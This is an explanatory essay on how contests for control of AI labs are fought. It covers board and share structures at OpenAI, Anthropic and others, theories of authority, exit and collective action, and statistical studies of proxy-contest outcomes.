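# How contests for control of AI labs are fought and what decides them

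## What a contest for control is and who holds power at AI labs

A contest for control is a struggle over who appoints or removes a company's leaders. One took place in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reversed the decision within days. In 2026, when members of OpenAI's staff pressed its president, Greg Brockman, over his political donations, they were campaigning about a leader's conduct. Contests for control and campaigns about conduct are easy to confuse because the same people often take part in both and use some of the same tactics.

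A few companies, usually called labs, build the most capable AI systems. Their leaders decide how fast to build, what to release and how much to spend on safety, and whoever can replace those leaders can change these decisions. Ordinary company law sets most of the rules for replacing them, but founders and two state governments have added some unusual ones.

### Boards, shares and proxies

A board of directors is a small group (Anthropic's has seven seats) that hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and supervises management. It meets occasionally, and the chief executive runs the company between meetings.

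In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, usually every year and with one vote per share. Most shareholders don't attend the meeting and instead vote by proxy, which means authorising somebody else to cast their votes as they direct. Normally the only candidates are the board's own nominees. In a proxy contest a shareholder, called the dissident, nominates rival candidates and asks the other shareholders to vote for them over the incumbents. Since September 2022 contested board elections in the United States have used a universal proxy card, a single ballot that lists both sides' candidates, so voters can choose some from each. Fund managers with stakes in thousands of companies often take advice on how to vote from proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis. Some contests are settled before the vote, typically with the board giving the dissident a seat.

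None of this helps a dissident if the other side already has more than half the votes. Many technology founders secure that majority by keeping super-voting shares, which have many votes each, and selling the public shares with one vote or none. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all new listings, the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

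A company can also slow a challenger by staggering its board elections. If the directors sit in three groups with three-year terms, only a third of the seats come up each year, so a challenger has to win two annual meetings in a row to get a majority. Large American companies have mostly dropped the practice. Anthropic plans to adopt it once its founders' special voting share lapses, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's listing documents.

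### How a chief executive loses the job

At a listed company, the directors normally decide by majority vote whether to dismiss the chief executive, so a shareholder who wants a change has to persuade the directors or replace them. A founder who loses the top job may keep a board seat and a block of votes, and with enough votes can elect new directors who will reappoint the founder.

In a venture-backed company the same majority vote applies, but each group of investors negotiates for the right to fill particular seats and writes that right into the company's charter or a private voting agreement. Anthropic was a company of this type until November 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written that October by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes who elected its board. Holders of common shares had elected two directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred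 shares, the kind that investors usually buy, had elected one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, had the right to elect four directors but had elected only three. With six sitting directors, a vote could tie. The charter let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, which he presumably would over his own dismissal. But a tied motion normally fails, so the three directors elected by the trust could not have removed him without another director's vote.

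A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors commonly choose their own successors, and a majority can dismiss the chief executive without answering to any electorate. Opponents of a board's decision have to win over sitting directors, get the state attorney general who supervises charities involved, or make the decision unworkable. OpenAI had this kind of board in 2023.

The head of a subsidiary has the least protection, because the parent company owns the shares and its executives can replace that person much as they would any other senior manager. A contract can change this. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) described a paper, written with OpenAI in mind, that calls the danger in such arrangements the "Ben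 & Jerry's risk": guardians of a mission may harm the investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended.

### Who can appoint and remove the labs' leaders

| Lab | Who can appoint and remove its leaders | Ownership and listing, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them; the directors choose the chief executive. | Private; has filed for a listing, expected in 2027 |
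| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors, and a shareholder vote that the founders dominate elects three; the board chooses the chief executive. | On Nasdaq since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management, under a board that Larry Page and Sergey Brin can elect with their majority of the votes. | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta's AI group | Mark Zuckerberg, as Meta's chief executive and the holder of most of its votes. | Division of Meta, a listed company |
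| xAI | Elon Musk, who has about 84% of the votes at its parent, SpaceX. | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Under the agreement that California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the nonprofit's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint those directors. The board can also remove them, but the agreement doesn't call that power "sole", so the campaign group Not For Private Gain describes it as non-exclusive. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Delaware's attorney general had announced a sole power to both appoint and remove directors, but the California text supports the narrower reading.

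The nonprofit may not act as a separate check on the company, because most of the people who supervise the company also direct it. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page of October 2026. Two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined OpenAI's board in July (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026). The company had filed for a stock market listing the month before (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026).

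Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, completed its share offering on 20 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that it raised $81.3 billion, the most of any offering in history and more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The buyers got very little say, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, with 50.1% of the general vote. The share has no claim on profits, but its votes are enough to fill the three board seats that the trust does not fill. If most of the co-founders cannot agree how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, as Lichtenberg explained. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders in that company.

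Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, stressed that the founders' majority of the general vote does not let them elect the whole board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as letting the founders run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with the employees, overrule the trustees. The two readings are compatible because Zinner was describing an ordinary election, while Mowshowitz was asking who would win a dispute between the founders and the trust.

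At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, a challenger would have to start with the parent company, where one or two founders hold most of the votes. Musk may soon gain similar control over Tesla. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the boards of SpaceX and Tesla formed special committees in October 2026 to explore a merger. Musk has about 20% of the votes at Tesla. Parekh (2026) estimated in *AI* that he could have about 74% in the combined company if SpaceX's super-voting shares carry over. Legal experts told The Business Times that shareholders who objected to the merger could do little about it (*Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla*, 2026).

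The table shows who has formal authority, the legal right to decide. Someone else can have real authority, the practical ability to make a decision hold. Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive in August 2026, but Parekh (2026) described Brockman as the boss in daily operations, with responsibilities that grew each time another executive left.

### Control, concessions and departures

Winning control means replacing the people with the final say, or keeping them in place against a challenge, and still holding that result a year later. The one-year condition is there because early wins can be reversed. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and seemed to have won that weekend, but he returned as CEO within days.

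Winning a concession means getting a decision, rule or payment changed while the same leaders stay in charge. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won several when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. One term required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum. The appointment is still a real concession, and it could matter more if other independent directors follow, but one seat in eleven does not change who has the final say.

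Some people leave and found a rival instead. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Musk helped to start OpenAI in 2015, left its board three years later and went on to found xAI. Both new companies became powerful, but the people who left gave up whatever say they had at OpenAI, and its leaders stayed. Musk later went to court to have OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had waited too long to sue (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He did not gain control of OpenAI, and the suit won him no concession from it.

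### Who counts as a safety-motivated faction

A safety-motivated faction is a group of people inside or around a lab who act together mainly to reduce the dangers of AI. Its members can hold any position, from engineer to director. It is hard to tell whether safety is a group's main motive, because nearly everyone in these fights claims to be protecting the public.

Anthropic justified its founders' extra votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted by KSL). When OpenAI filed for a listing, Altman argued in a post that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI. Musk sued to defend OpenAI's nonprofit purpose while running a competitor. All three may have been sincere, but each argument also helped its author keep control of a company or press a claim against one, so the words alone are weak evidence of motive.

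People's motives are easier to judge from what they did when safety conflicted with their own interests, including whether they gave up money or office, asked for something that would slow their own products, or had made the same complaint before there was any power to win. Even then, motives are mixed. Former OpenAI directors testified that Altman had misled them, as Fortune noted, and a director with no interest in AI risk would also object to being misled.

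A group such as Anthropic's trust also shouldn't be counted as a safety-motivated faction merely because of its official role or stated purpose. Anthropic describes the trust as independent, with expertise that includes AI safety. In October 2026 its four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", though trustees' careers prove little about what they would do in a crisis.

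### What contestants bring

Votes are the most obvious resource, but shareholders do not always have them. Amazon and Google together held about 28% of Anthropic's stock just after the listing, according to figures Zinner took from the prospectus, but they could not use any of it in the general vote.

Skilled staff can leave, which gives them power that no charter can allocate. An exit threat is a credible warning that staff, investors or customers will leave unless they get what they ask for. A threat by staff is most credible when a rival is ready to hire the whole group.

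Money and computing power matter because labs commit themselves to so much of both. Anthropic had roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 2026. Its suppliers hold contractual rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautioned that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Investors can also apply pressure, as SoftBank did when it made part of its $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025 conditional on a restructuring.

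Directors have less information than it appears from outside, because they see largely what management chooses to show them. This gives a chief executive an advantage over the people who can dismiss him. Anthropic's pre-listing charter gave the trust some protection by requiring the company to notify it before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Outsiders had less information, and loops complained in October 2026 that the agreement governing the trust was still secret.

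Legal standing is the right to bring a claim that a court will hear. Musk could afford a three-week trial, but he lost because he had sued after the time limit, and the jury never reached the merits. State attorneys general are better placed in a dispute over a charity because supervising charities is part of their job.

Public and government support matters in practice because campaigners with no votes and no board seat can still give arguments and evidence to an official who has the power to act. In September, for example, Not For Private Gain (2026) listed what OpenAI should put in its first report under the restructuring agreements so that the public and the attorneys general could judge the company's progress.

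## Why holding the votes may not be enough: theories of authority, exit and collective action

A board's right to dismiss a chief executive is worth little if the board cannot make the dismissal last. Economists and sociologists have several theories of how people with a legal majority can lose, and most of these theories are decades older than the AI labs. They describe mechanisms that could operate in a contest for control, but statistics and case histories are needed to show how often they do.

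### Boards that approve what they don't understand

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects or do nothing. One of its examples is a board and its management. At first neither knows what each project is worth, but both know that at least one would be a disaster. They then investigate, and the boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, while the subordinate has probability e.

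A boss who has learned enough about the options picks her own favourite. If only her subordinate has learned enough, he proposes his favourite, and she either approves it or does nothing, since choosing blind is too risky. As long as their interests overlap a little, she does better by approving. He therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that she has learned enough and e is the probability that he has. Suppose a board keeps all its legal powers but understands only a fifth of the decisions that reach it, while the chief executive understands nine-tenths. The chief executive's choice then prevails 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and the board's 20%. In the other 8% of cases, neither knows enough to act.

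Subordinates gain real authority when the boss has too much to supervise, when decisions are urgent, and often when several supervisors each leave the checking to the others. The two bank chiefs who joined OpenAI's board in July 2026, for example, each have another large company to run. Aghion and Tirole also treated a proxy contest, like the impeachment of a president, as a costly way to take back delegated power. In their account, it makes sense only when leaving things alone would cause a large loss.

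Distrust makes the boss's position worse. In the model, a subordinate volunteers what he knows only if the boss's favourite project would give him a large enough share of what he could get from his own. With the numbers above, that share has to exceed 90%. So a safety-motivated board that suspects its chief executive should expect to hear less from him just when it needs to know more. Board seats alone would change few everyday decisions, and the faction would also need its own sources, such as staff who report directly to the directors. If poorly informed boards regularly overruled management and their decisions held, that would be evidence against the theory. But counting how often boards refuse proposals is not enough to test it, because, as Aghion and Tirole pointed out, people don't propose what they expect the boss to reject.

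Their basic model leaves out quitting because it assumes that neither side ever does badly enough to want to leave. That is a serious omission for contests over a chief executive. Directors can dismiss the chief executive on their own information, but then they have to find a successor and keep staff and investors. They usually have only days to do this, and the executives understand these matters better than they do.

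### When the valuable assets are people

The property-rights theory of the firm starts from the ownership of assets. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, defined ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. As Moore (1991) stressed in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, nobody can buy or sell a person's skills. An owner therefore influences people by controlling the assets they need for their work.

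In Hart and Moore's yacht example, a chef works in the interest of whoever can exclude him from the yacht. He can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one customer, a tycoon, but has to bargain over the reward afterwards. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. An equal three-way split would give him 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone, gets 120, and learns it.

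A researcher can do little without a lab's computing clusters and trained models. But if a rival offers equally good ones, a researcher who is locked out loses almost nothing.

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) argued that access to a critical resource can be a better source of power than ownership. The resource may be a machine, an idea or a talented person. *In Search of New Foundations* (Zingales, 2000) described how this power builds up. Whoever controls the resource decides who gets to work closely with it, and those people specialise until they are worth more together than apart. In time their working relationships become the most valuable thing in the company. Shareholders don't own those relationships, and the person at their centre may be able to leave and take the whole group along.

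Zingales's example is the British advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. In 1994 its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous package of share options for himself. American fund managers with 30% of the shares were furious, and the shareholders voted it down. Saatchi left, and several senior executives followed. Their new agency soon took some of the old one's most important accounts, so the fund managers' victory in the vote badly damaged the company they had invested in.

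*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) argues that directors could have done something about this earlier by taking an interest in who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients, instead of leaving that to management and supervising only appointments and pay. Running research teams and allocating computing power may therefore give a safety-motivated faction more influence than a board seat. By the same reasoning, safety researchers have little leverage if the lab's products don't depend on them.

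This argument may be weaker for AI labs than for advertising agencies. Rajan and Zingales assumed that easy finance had made physical assets simple to replace. Employees do take ideas with them when they leave. Zingales cited a finding that people who had copied or adapted an idea from a previous job founded 71% of the companies on one list of fast-growing young American firms. But the size of Anthropic's computing commitments suggests that people leaving a leading lab would also need an organization that could give them access to a great many chips. If a lab lost its leader and most of its senior researchers and still kept its position, that would be good evidence that the chips and models mattered more than the people.

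### Why an easy exit can help or hurt

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them arguing longer before they leave.

When people can leave easily, their complaints carry more force because management knows they have somewhere to go. But they also have less reason to complain, since leaving is easier than winning an argument. Those who care most about quality often leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to road transport, and the railways could rely on public money to cover the lost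 revenue.

Employees who jointly threaten to leave unless a demand is met use exit to strengthen their voice, whereas resignations one at a time leave fewer people inside to object. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival, for instance, OpenAI lost their objections along with their labour. Safety researchers with good offers elsewhere will therefore probably find it easy to leave and hard to keep a faction together, and a chief executive may be glad to see them go.

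Hirschman's theory allows for both outcomes, so it is hard to refute unless someone says beforehand which to expect. A reasonable test is whether joint threats to leave change policies more often than staggered departures by similar people. If they don't, the distinction would not matter much.

### How a petition tips

People who all want to make a joint threat may still each wait for others to go first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, but he listed strikes among the applications.

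If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the next, until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical. For the same reason, the number of names on a petition is a poor guide to what the staff think.

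Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave a simple check in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, with thresholds measured in numbers of people instead of shares. In a group of N people, everyone joins only if, for every whole number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have a threshold of L or less.

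In this invented example, the board of a lab with 770 staff has dismissed a popular chief executive, and staff are passing round a letter that threatens resignation unless he returns. Fifty people would sign even if nobody else did. Another 150 will sign once the letter has 40 names, 350 will sign once it has 300, 200 will sign once it has 500, and 20 will never sign. The first 50 signatures bring in the group of 150, but the letter then stops at 200 names, or 26% of the staff, because the next group is waiting for 300.

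Then a rival offers a job to anyone who leaves, which makes signing less risky and lowers every threshold by 60. The staff are also waiting for a tender offer, an arranged sale of their shares for cash, and they believe the buyers will withdraw unless the old leader returns. That makes success worth more to them and lowers every threshold by another 60.

| Situation | Names the 350 wait for | Names the 200 wait for | Final signatures |
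|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| Job offer only | 240 | 440 | 200 |
| Share sale only | 240 | 440 | 200 |
| Both | 180 | 380 | 750 |

Neither change has a visible effect alone. With both, the 200 early names are enough to get the group of 350 to sign, and the resulting 550 are enough to bring in the next 200. In the end 97% of the staff sign, though nobody has changed their mind about the dismissal. The result is also fragile. If 20 of the early signers had flatly refused, the letter would still have reached 730 names, but with 21 refusals it would have stopped at 179.

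The share sale lowers each employee's threshold (the number of colleagues who must sign first) only because staff expect the dismissal to wreck the sale. If they thought the present board would complete the sale and exclude anyone who signed, the sale would raise their thresholds. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter of this kind in November 2023, while a share sale was pending, but nobody measured their thresholds.

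People also give some colleagues more weight than others. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, and a bystander will join once participation reaches 50%. He has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined. If he counts each friend twice, he sees 63 out of 120 taking part, or 52.5%, so he joins. Hidden supporters don't draw in anyone else, so a public running count of signatures should speed up a petition. A board that hears few complaints may have hundreds of staff who are close to signing.

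The people in Granovetter's model follow their thresholds exactly, which real people don't. Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people occasionally join too early or hold back. They drew groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With a little randomness, all of them reached it within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, but groups of ten remained hard to predict. A lab's staff is closer in size to the large groups, so a few impulsive signatures might well carry a letter past a gap like the one at 179. A board is about the size of the groups of ten, so its behaviour may be harder to predict.

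A safety petition starts at a disadvantage. Its signers may be asking for something that would delay products and lower the value of their own shares, so each employee will want to see more colleagues sign first. A rival is also less likely to offer jobs to everyone who signs. Even if most of the staff sympathized, the petition would stall without people willing to be the thirtieth or the hundredth to sign.

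Granovetter accepted that his threshold model would be of little interest where most people would act alone or not at all. A letter would be such a case if its signers all decided without looking at the count. Inferring thresholds afterwards from the order of signing explains little by itself, so the real test is to predict how a different group will behave. Granovetter reported one attempt, in which David Dozier used family planning data from 18 Korean villages to predict behavior in five others. The threshold model beat standard methods only when Dozier could explain more than half of the variation in individual thresholds.

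### When a board can hold out

Suppose everyone really will leave unless the board concedes. The board can then hold out only if a walkout would serve its own aims better than conceding would.

Directors usually cannot be sure whether staff will walk out. If p is the chance of a walkout, C is the value of conceding, and standing firm is worth H if the staff stay and W if they leave, the directors should hold out when pW + (1 − p)H > C. With H = 100, C = 40 and W = 10, they should hold out whenever p is below two-thirds. A letter with 200 names might leave p well below that, but one with 750 names and a job offer behind it would not.

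For a commercial board, W is close to zero because a lab without staff earns nothing, so the board will concede. But if a charity's board has a duty to humanity, and its directors believe that the company under its old leader would be worse than no company, then W > C even if the walkout destroys the business. In theory, this board should be the hardest to move, and threatening to wreck the company would be useless.

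But the staff would still exist after a walkout, so W is the sum of R, the value of whatever the board still controls, and S, the value of what the departing staff do next, both judged by the board's aims. Suppose conceding is worth −20 and the walkout leaves nothing useful, so R = 0. If the staff scatter and the work stops, S is about zero and the board should hold out. If they all move to a rival and carry on with fewer safeguards, S might be −50, and the same board with the same mission should concede. A mission that permits the company's destruction therefore helps the board only if destroying the company would stop or slow the work.

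The directors also vote as individuals, each with a reputation and perhaps a lawsuit to worry about. If the majority is narrow, one director changing their mind can reverse the decision. The directors also have to guess at R and S quickly, with the poor information that Aghion and Tirole described.

Directors who give way can still ask for something in return, such as an inquiry or a say in who replaces them, because the staff would presumably rather avoid the upheaval of moving. A safety-motivated board facing a united staff and a willing rival should therefore be able to win a concession even as it loses control. If a safety-motivated board gave way when the staff had nowhere to continue the work, and its directors still thought destruction the better outcome, something else would have to explain the decision, perhaps fear of lawsuits or exhaustion.

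## Who wins proxy contests: the statistical studies

Theories of authority and exit explain how people with a legal majority can lose, but only a count of real contests can show how often challengers win. The best data come from listed American companies, where dissidents have fought hundreds of proxy contests since the 1950s and researchers have compared the winners with the losers. In recent decades, dissidents have won something in roughly half of the contests that reached a vote. That figure includes partial wins and excludes disputes that never reached a vote, so it doesn't measure the chance that anyone with a complaint about a company will change who runs it.

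### From the first stake to the vote

*Picking Friends Before Picking (Proxy) Fights* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses as its example the fight over the chemical company DuPont, which followed the usual order of events. The activist investor Trian Partners, which held 2.7% of the shares by the time of the vote, began talks with DuPont's management in mid-2013. It wanted lower costs, a simpler corporate structure and changes in how DuPont invested its money. By early 2015 the two sides still could not agree on board seats, so Trian nominated four candidates, including its founder, Nelson Peltz.

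A dissident has to nominate candidates before the company's deadline. It also files a proxy statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and an investor with a stake of 5% or more has to disclose it. Both sides then send voters their material, and the proxy advisers publish recommendations. Until the meeting, the company can offer a settlement or the dissident can withdraw.

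In May 2015, DuPont's shareholders rejected all four of Trian's candidates. Peltz got 45.8% of the votes and the least popular incumbent got 53.5%. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which mainly run index funds, voted almost entirely for the incumbents, and Peltz would have won a seat if any one of them had switched. DuPont then cut costs and spun off businesses, much as Trian had wanted, which was arguably a concession.

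Most campaigns end well before a shareholder vote. More than 400 US companies faced activist demands in the first half of 2026, according to Sodali & Co's *New Diligent Market Intelligence report finds fewer proxy fights* (2026). Diligent, the data firm behind that report, counted only 12 US proxy contests in those months. Many of the demands presumably had nothing to do with board seats, but even declared contests usually end without a vote. In Brav and colleagues' sample of 659 contests from 2007 to 2017, shareholders voted in 31.4%, 49.2% settled, and the dissident withdrew in the other 19.4%.

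Cost is one reason activists abandon campaigns. In *The Costs of Shareholder Activism*, Gantchev (2010) modelled a campaign as a sequence of decisions in which an activist negotiates, then asks for board seats, then starts a proxy contest, and can give up at each stage. A campaign that reached a proxy contest cost an average of $10.71 million. Costs took more than two-thirds of activists' returns, leaving the average activist with a net return close to zero, although the most successful quarter did better than on their other investments.

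*Counting the cost of a proxy fight* (Booth, 2025) reports, from Diligent's data, that in 2025 companies expected to spend an average of $4.6 million on a proxy contest and activists $1.8 million. Ten years earlier the averages were $1.6 million and about $636,000. The largest fights cost far more. The investment firm Ancora's campaign at U.S. Steel cost an estimated $36.5 million.

A dissident pays for its own campaign, but every shareholder gains if the company improves. Dissidents therefore tend to own enough shares to make the expense worthwhile. Hedge funds started about 80% of the contests that Brav and colleagues studied.

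### What counts as a win

Brav and colleagues counted a dissident as the winner if at least one of its candidates got a seat. Older studies often measured whether the dissident took control of the company. *Shareholder Voting in Proxy Contests for Corporate Control, Uncontested Director Elections* (Thomas and Tricker, 2017) reviews several of them. Sidley, a law firm that advises companies facing activists, published a more recent count in *How Three Years of the Universal Proxy Card Rules Have Changed Proxy* (2025).

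| Evidence | Contests | Definition of a win | Dissidents' win rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Older studies reviewed by Thomas and Tricker | Three separate samples | Control of the company | 25% to 35% |
| Brav and colleagues | 207 votes, 2007 to 2017 | At least one seat | 51.7% |
| Sidley, before universal proxy cards | 31 votes from 2018 | At least one seat | 39% |
| Sidley, with universal proxy cards | 25 votes to August 2025 | At least one seat | 48% |

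The rates are not strictly comparable because Sidley counted only companies in the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest listed US companies, while Brav and colleagues included many smaller ones.

Few dissidents ask for control, so most of the wins in the lower three rows are closer to concessions. Thomas and Tricker cited an estimate that 81% of proxy contests were attempts to gain influence or representation. The win rates also cover only seats won at the vote, so they don't show who was running the company a year later.

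### Why half is not an even chance

The contests that reach a vote are close partly because a board that expects to lose has good reason to settle, and a dissident who expects to lose has good reason to withdraw.

Brav and colleagues found unusually direct evidence of this in the votes that some mutual funds had cast before a last-minute settlement or withdrawal, which stayed in the funds' published records even though they no longer counted. The share of funds that had supported the board's full list of candidates was only 43.8% where the board settled, 82.1% where the dissident withdrew, and 50.6% in the contests that went ahead.

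In their data, about 0.51% of companies had a contest that went to a vote in any one year, and about 0.80% had one that settled. Among 10,000 companies, that is roughly 50 votes and 80 settlements a year. Suppose that at 1,000 of these companies, a shareholder has a grievance and wants a board seat. The 1,000 is invented, as are the chances of winning in the table below, except for the 50% in the first row.

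| What happens to the grievance | Cases | Chance of winning if it went to a vote | Expected wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It reaches a vote | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| The company settles | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| The shareholder withdraws or never starts | 870 | 5% | 43.5 |
| All grievances | 1,000 | 13% | 132.5 |

Someone who studied only the votes would find a win rate of 50%, but a grievance chosen at random would have a 13% chance of winning. The 13% figure assumes that abandoned grievances would have won 5% of the time, a rate nobody can observe. If they would have won 20% of the time, the overall chance would still be only 26%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, they would have to win 47% of the time, making them nearly as strong as the cases on which investors chose to spend millions.

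The published rates probably also overstate the odds for amateurs, such as people who buy a few shares in an AI company to make a point about safety, because researchers excluded contests like theirs. Brav and colleagues dropped contests in which the dissident owned almost no shares, because money was probably not the main motive. Sidley excluded "gadfly nominations", meaning candidates put up by small, persistent critics.

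Selection can also hide some of the dissidents' influence. Fos (2017), in *The Disciplinary Effects of Proxy Contests*, examined all US contests from 1994 to 2012 and found that the target's shares rose an average of 6.5% more than expected around the announcement. Fos has also found that companies take steps to raise their value when a contest becomes more likely, which makes them less attractive targets. The threat of a contest can therefore change a company's policy even when no contest takes place, and counts of votes leave these cases out.

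### What the universal ballot changed

Before September 2022, each side sent out its own proxy card, and a shareholder voting by proxy had to choose one. Someone who wanted a single new director had to use the dissident's card and give up the chance to vote for most of the incumbents. Some funds compromised by leaving parts of the card blank. In Brav and colleagues' sample, close to 18% of all the cards that funds returned, counting both sides' cards, withheld support from some of the dissident's candidates.

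The universal proxy card removed this problem. *Who Are the Real Winners Under UPC?*, by Giblin and Black, reported after two years that activists had won fewer seats, although many people had expected the card to help them. Sidley's count helps explain how this could happen even though dissidents won at least one seat more often. Shareholders could now replace the weakest incumbent with the strongest challenger and leave everyone else in place. Dissidents won exactly one seat in 24% of votes, up from 10%, but won at least half the seats they sought in only 24%, down from 39%. When they won any seats, they took an average of 1.8, down from 2.9.

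Winning full control of a board became even rarer. Dissidents succeeded in half of their attempts in the earlier period and in none of their four attempts afterwards. But Sidley left two successive fights at the medical technology company Masimo out of the later figure, on the ground that the company's failures were so fundamental. This exclusion favors boards, which Sidley defends, because a challenger ought to win when a company has failed badly.

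The rise from 39% to 48% is weak evidence of any change because it compares 12 wins in 31 votes with 12 wins in 25. If two of the later wins had been losses, the rate would have been 40%. The shift towards single seats is more convincing because it fits what the new ballot allows voters to do, but it is also based on only a few elections.

### Settlements in 2026

Very few contests reached a vote in the first half of 2026. Diligent counted 12 contests, a third fewer than a year earlier, and activists gained 84 of their 85 board seats through settlements, according to Governance Intelligence's *US activists overwhelmingly opted for settlements in 2026 proxy season, research shows* (2026). Settlements already accounted for 89% of the seats activists won in 2025 (Diligent, 2026).

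Other counts use different definitions but give similar results. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Saffari, 2026) found that six of 98 completed campaigns went to a shareholder vote, and some of those six were about mergers. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) covered only proxy contests at companies worth at least $250 million. By 1 June, shareholders had voted in one of these, at the supermarket chain Ingles Markets, where the dissident won the one seat it sought. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) used a broader definition and counted 36 contests in the Russell 3000, only four of them for control.

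Settling is cheaper for an activist. Booth put the average cost in 2025 at $700,000 for activists who settled and nearly $5 million for those who won a seat. Crozier and colleagues wrote that votes had become harder to predict, which gives both sides a reason to settle.

Activists may sometimes get a new chief executive without a vote. Saffari counted 49 chief executives who left within a year of an activist targeting their company. But struggling companies replace their leaders anyway, and the count has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the 49 would have stayed otherwise.

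### The predictors, from the best supported to the weakest

Bad results and friendly shareholders aren't randomly distributed across companies, so each predictor of the outcome may partly reflect some other factor. Still, some findings have held up better than others.

Of the factors linked to dissident wins, poor company performance has been studied the longest. Thomas and Tricker described a 1965 study by Duvall and Austin of 45 contests for control. Return on equity was 12 percentage points below the industry average at the 15 companies where dissidents won, and 4.8 points below it where they lost. Lee Harris's later study of 190 contests from 2006 to 2009 found that share returns over the previous five years averaged −10.4% where dissidents won and 4.8% where they lost, but the difference was no longer significant in a regression.

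Brav and colleagues dealt with selection more carefully. They estimated which companies would face a contest and how it would end, then used that estimate to correct their analysis of the votes. Funds supported dissidents more at companies with low profits, low valuations or poor share returns, and this link with performance was stronger after the correction. Bad results plausibly cause some of this support, since shareholders who are losing money have more reason to want new directors.

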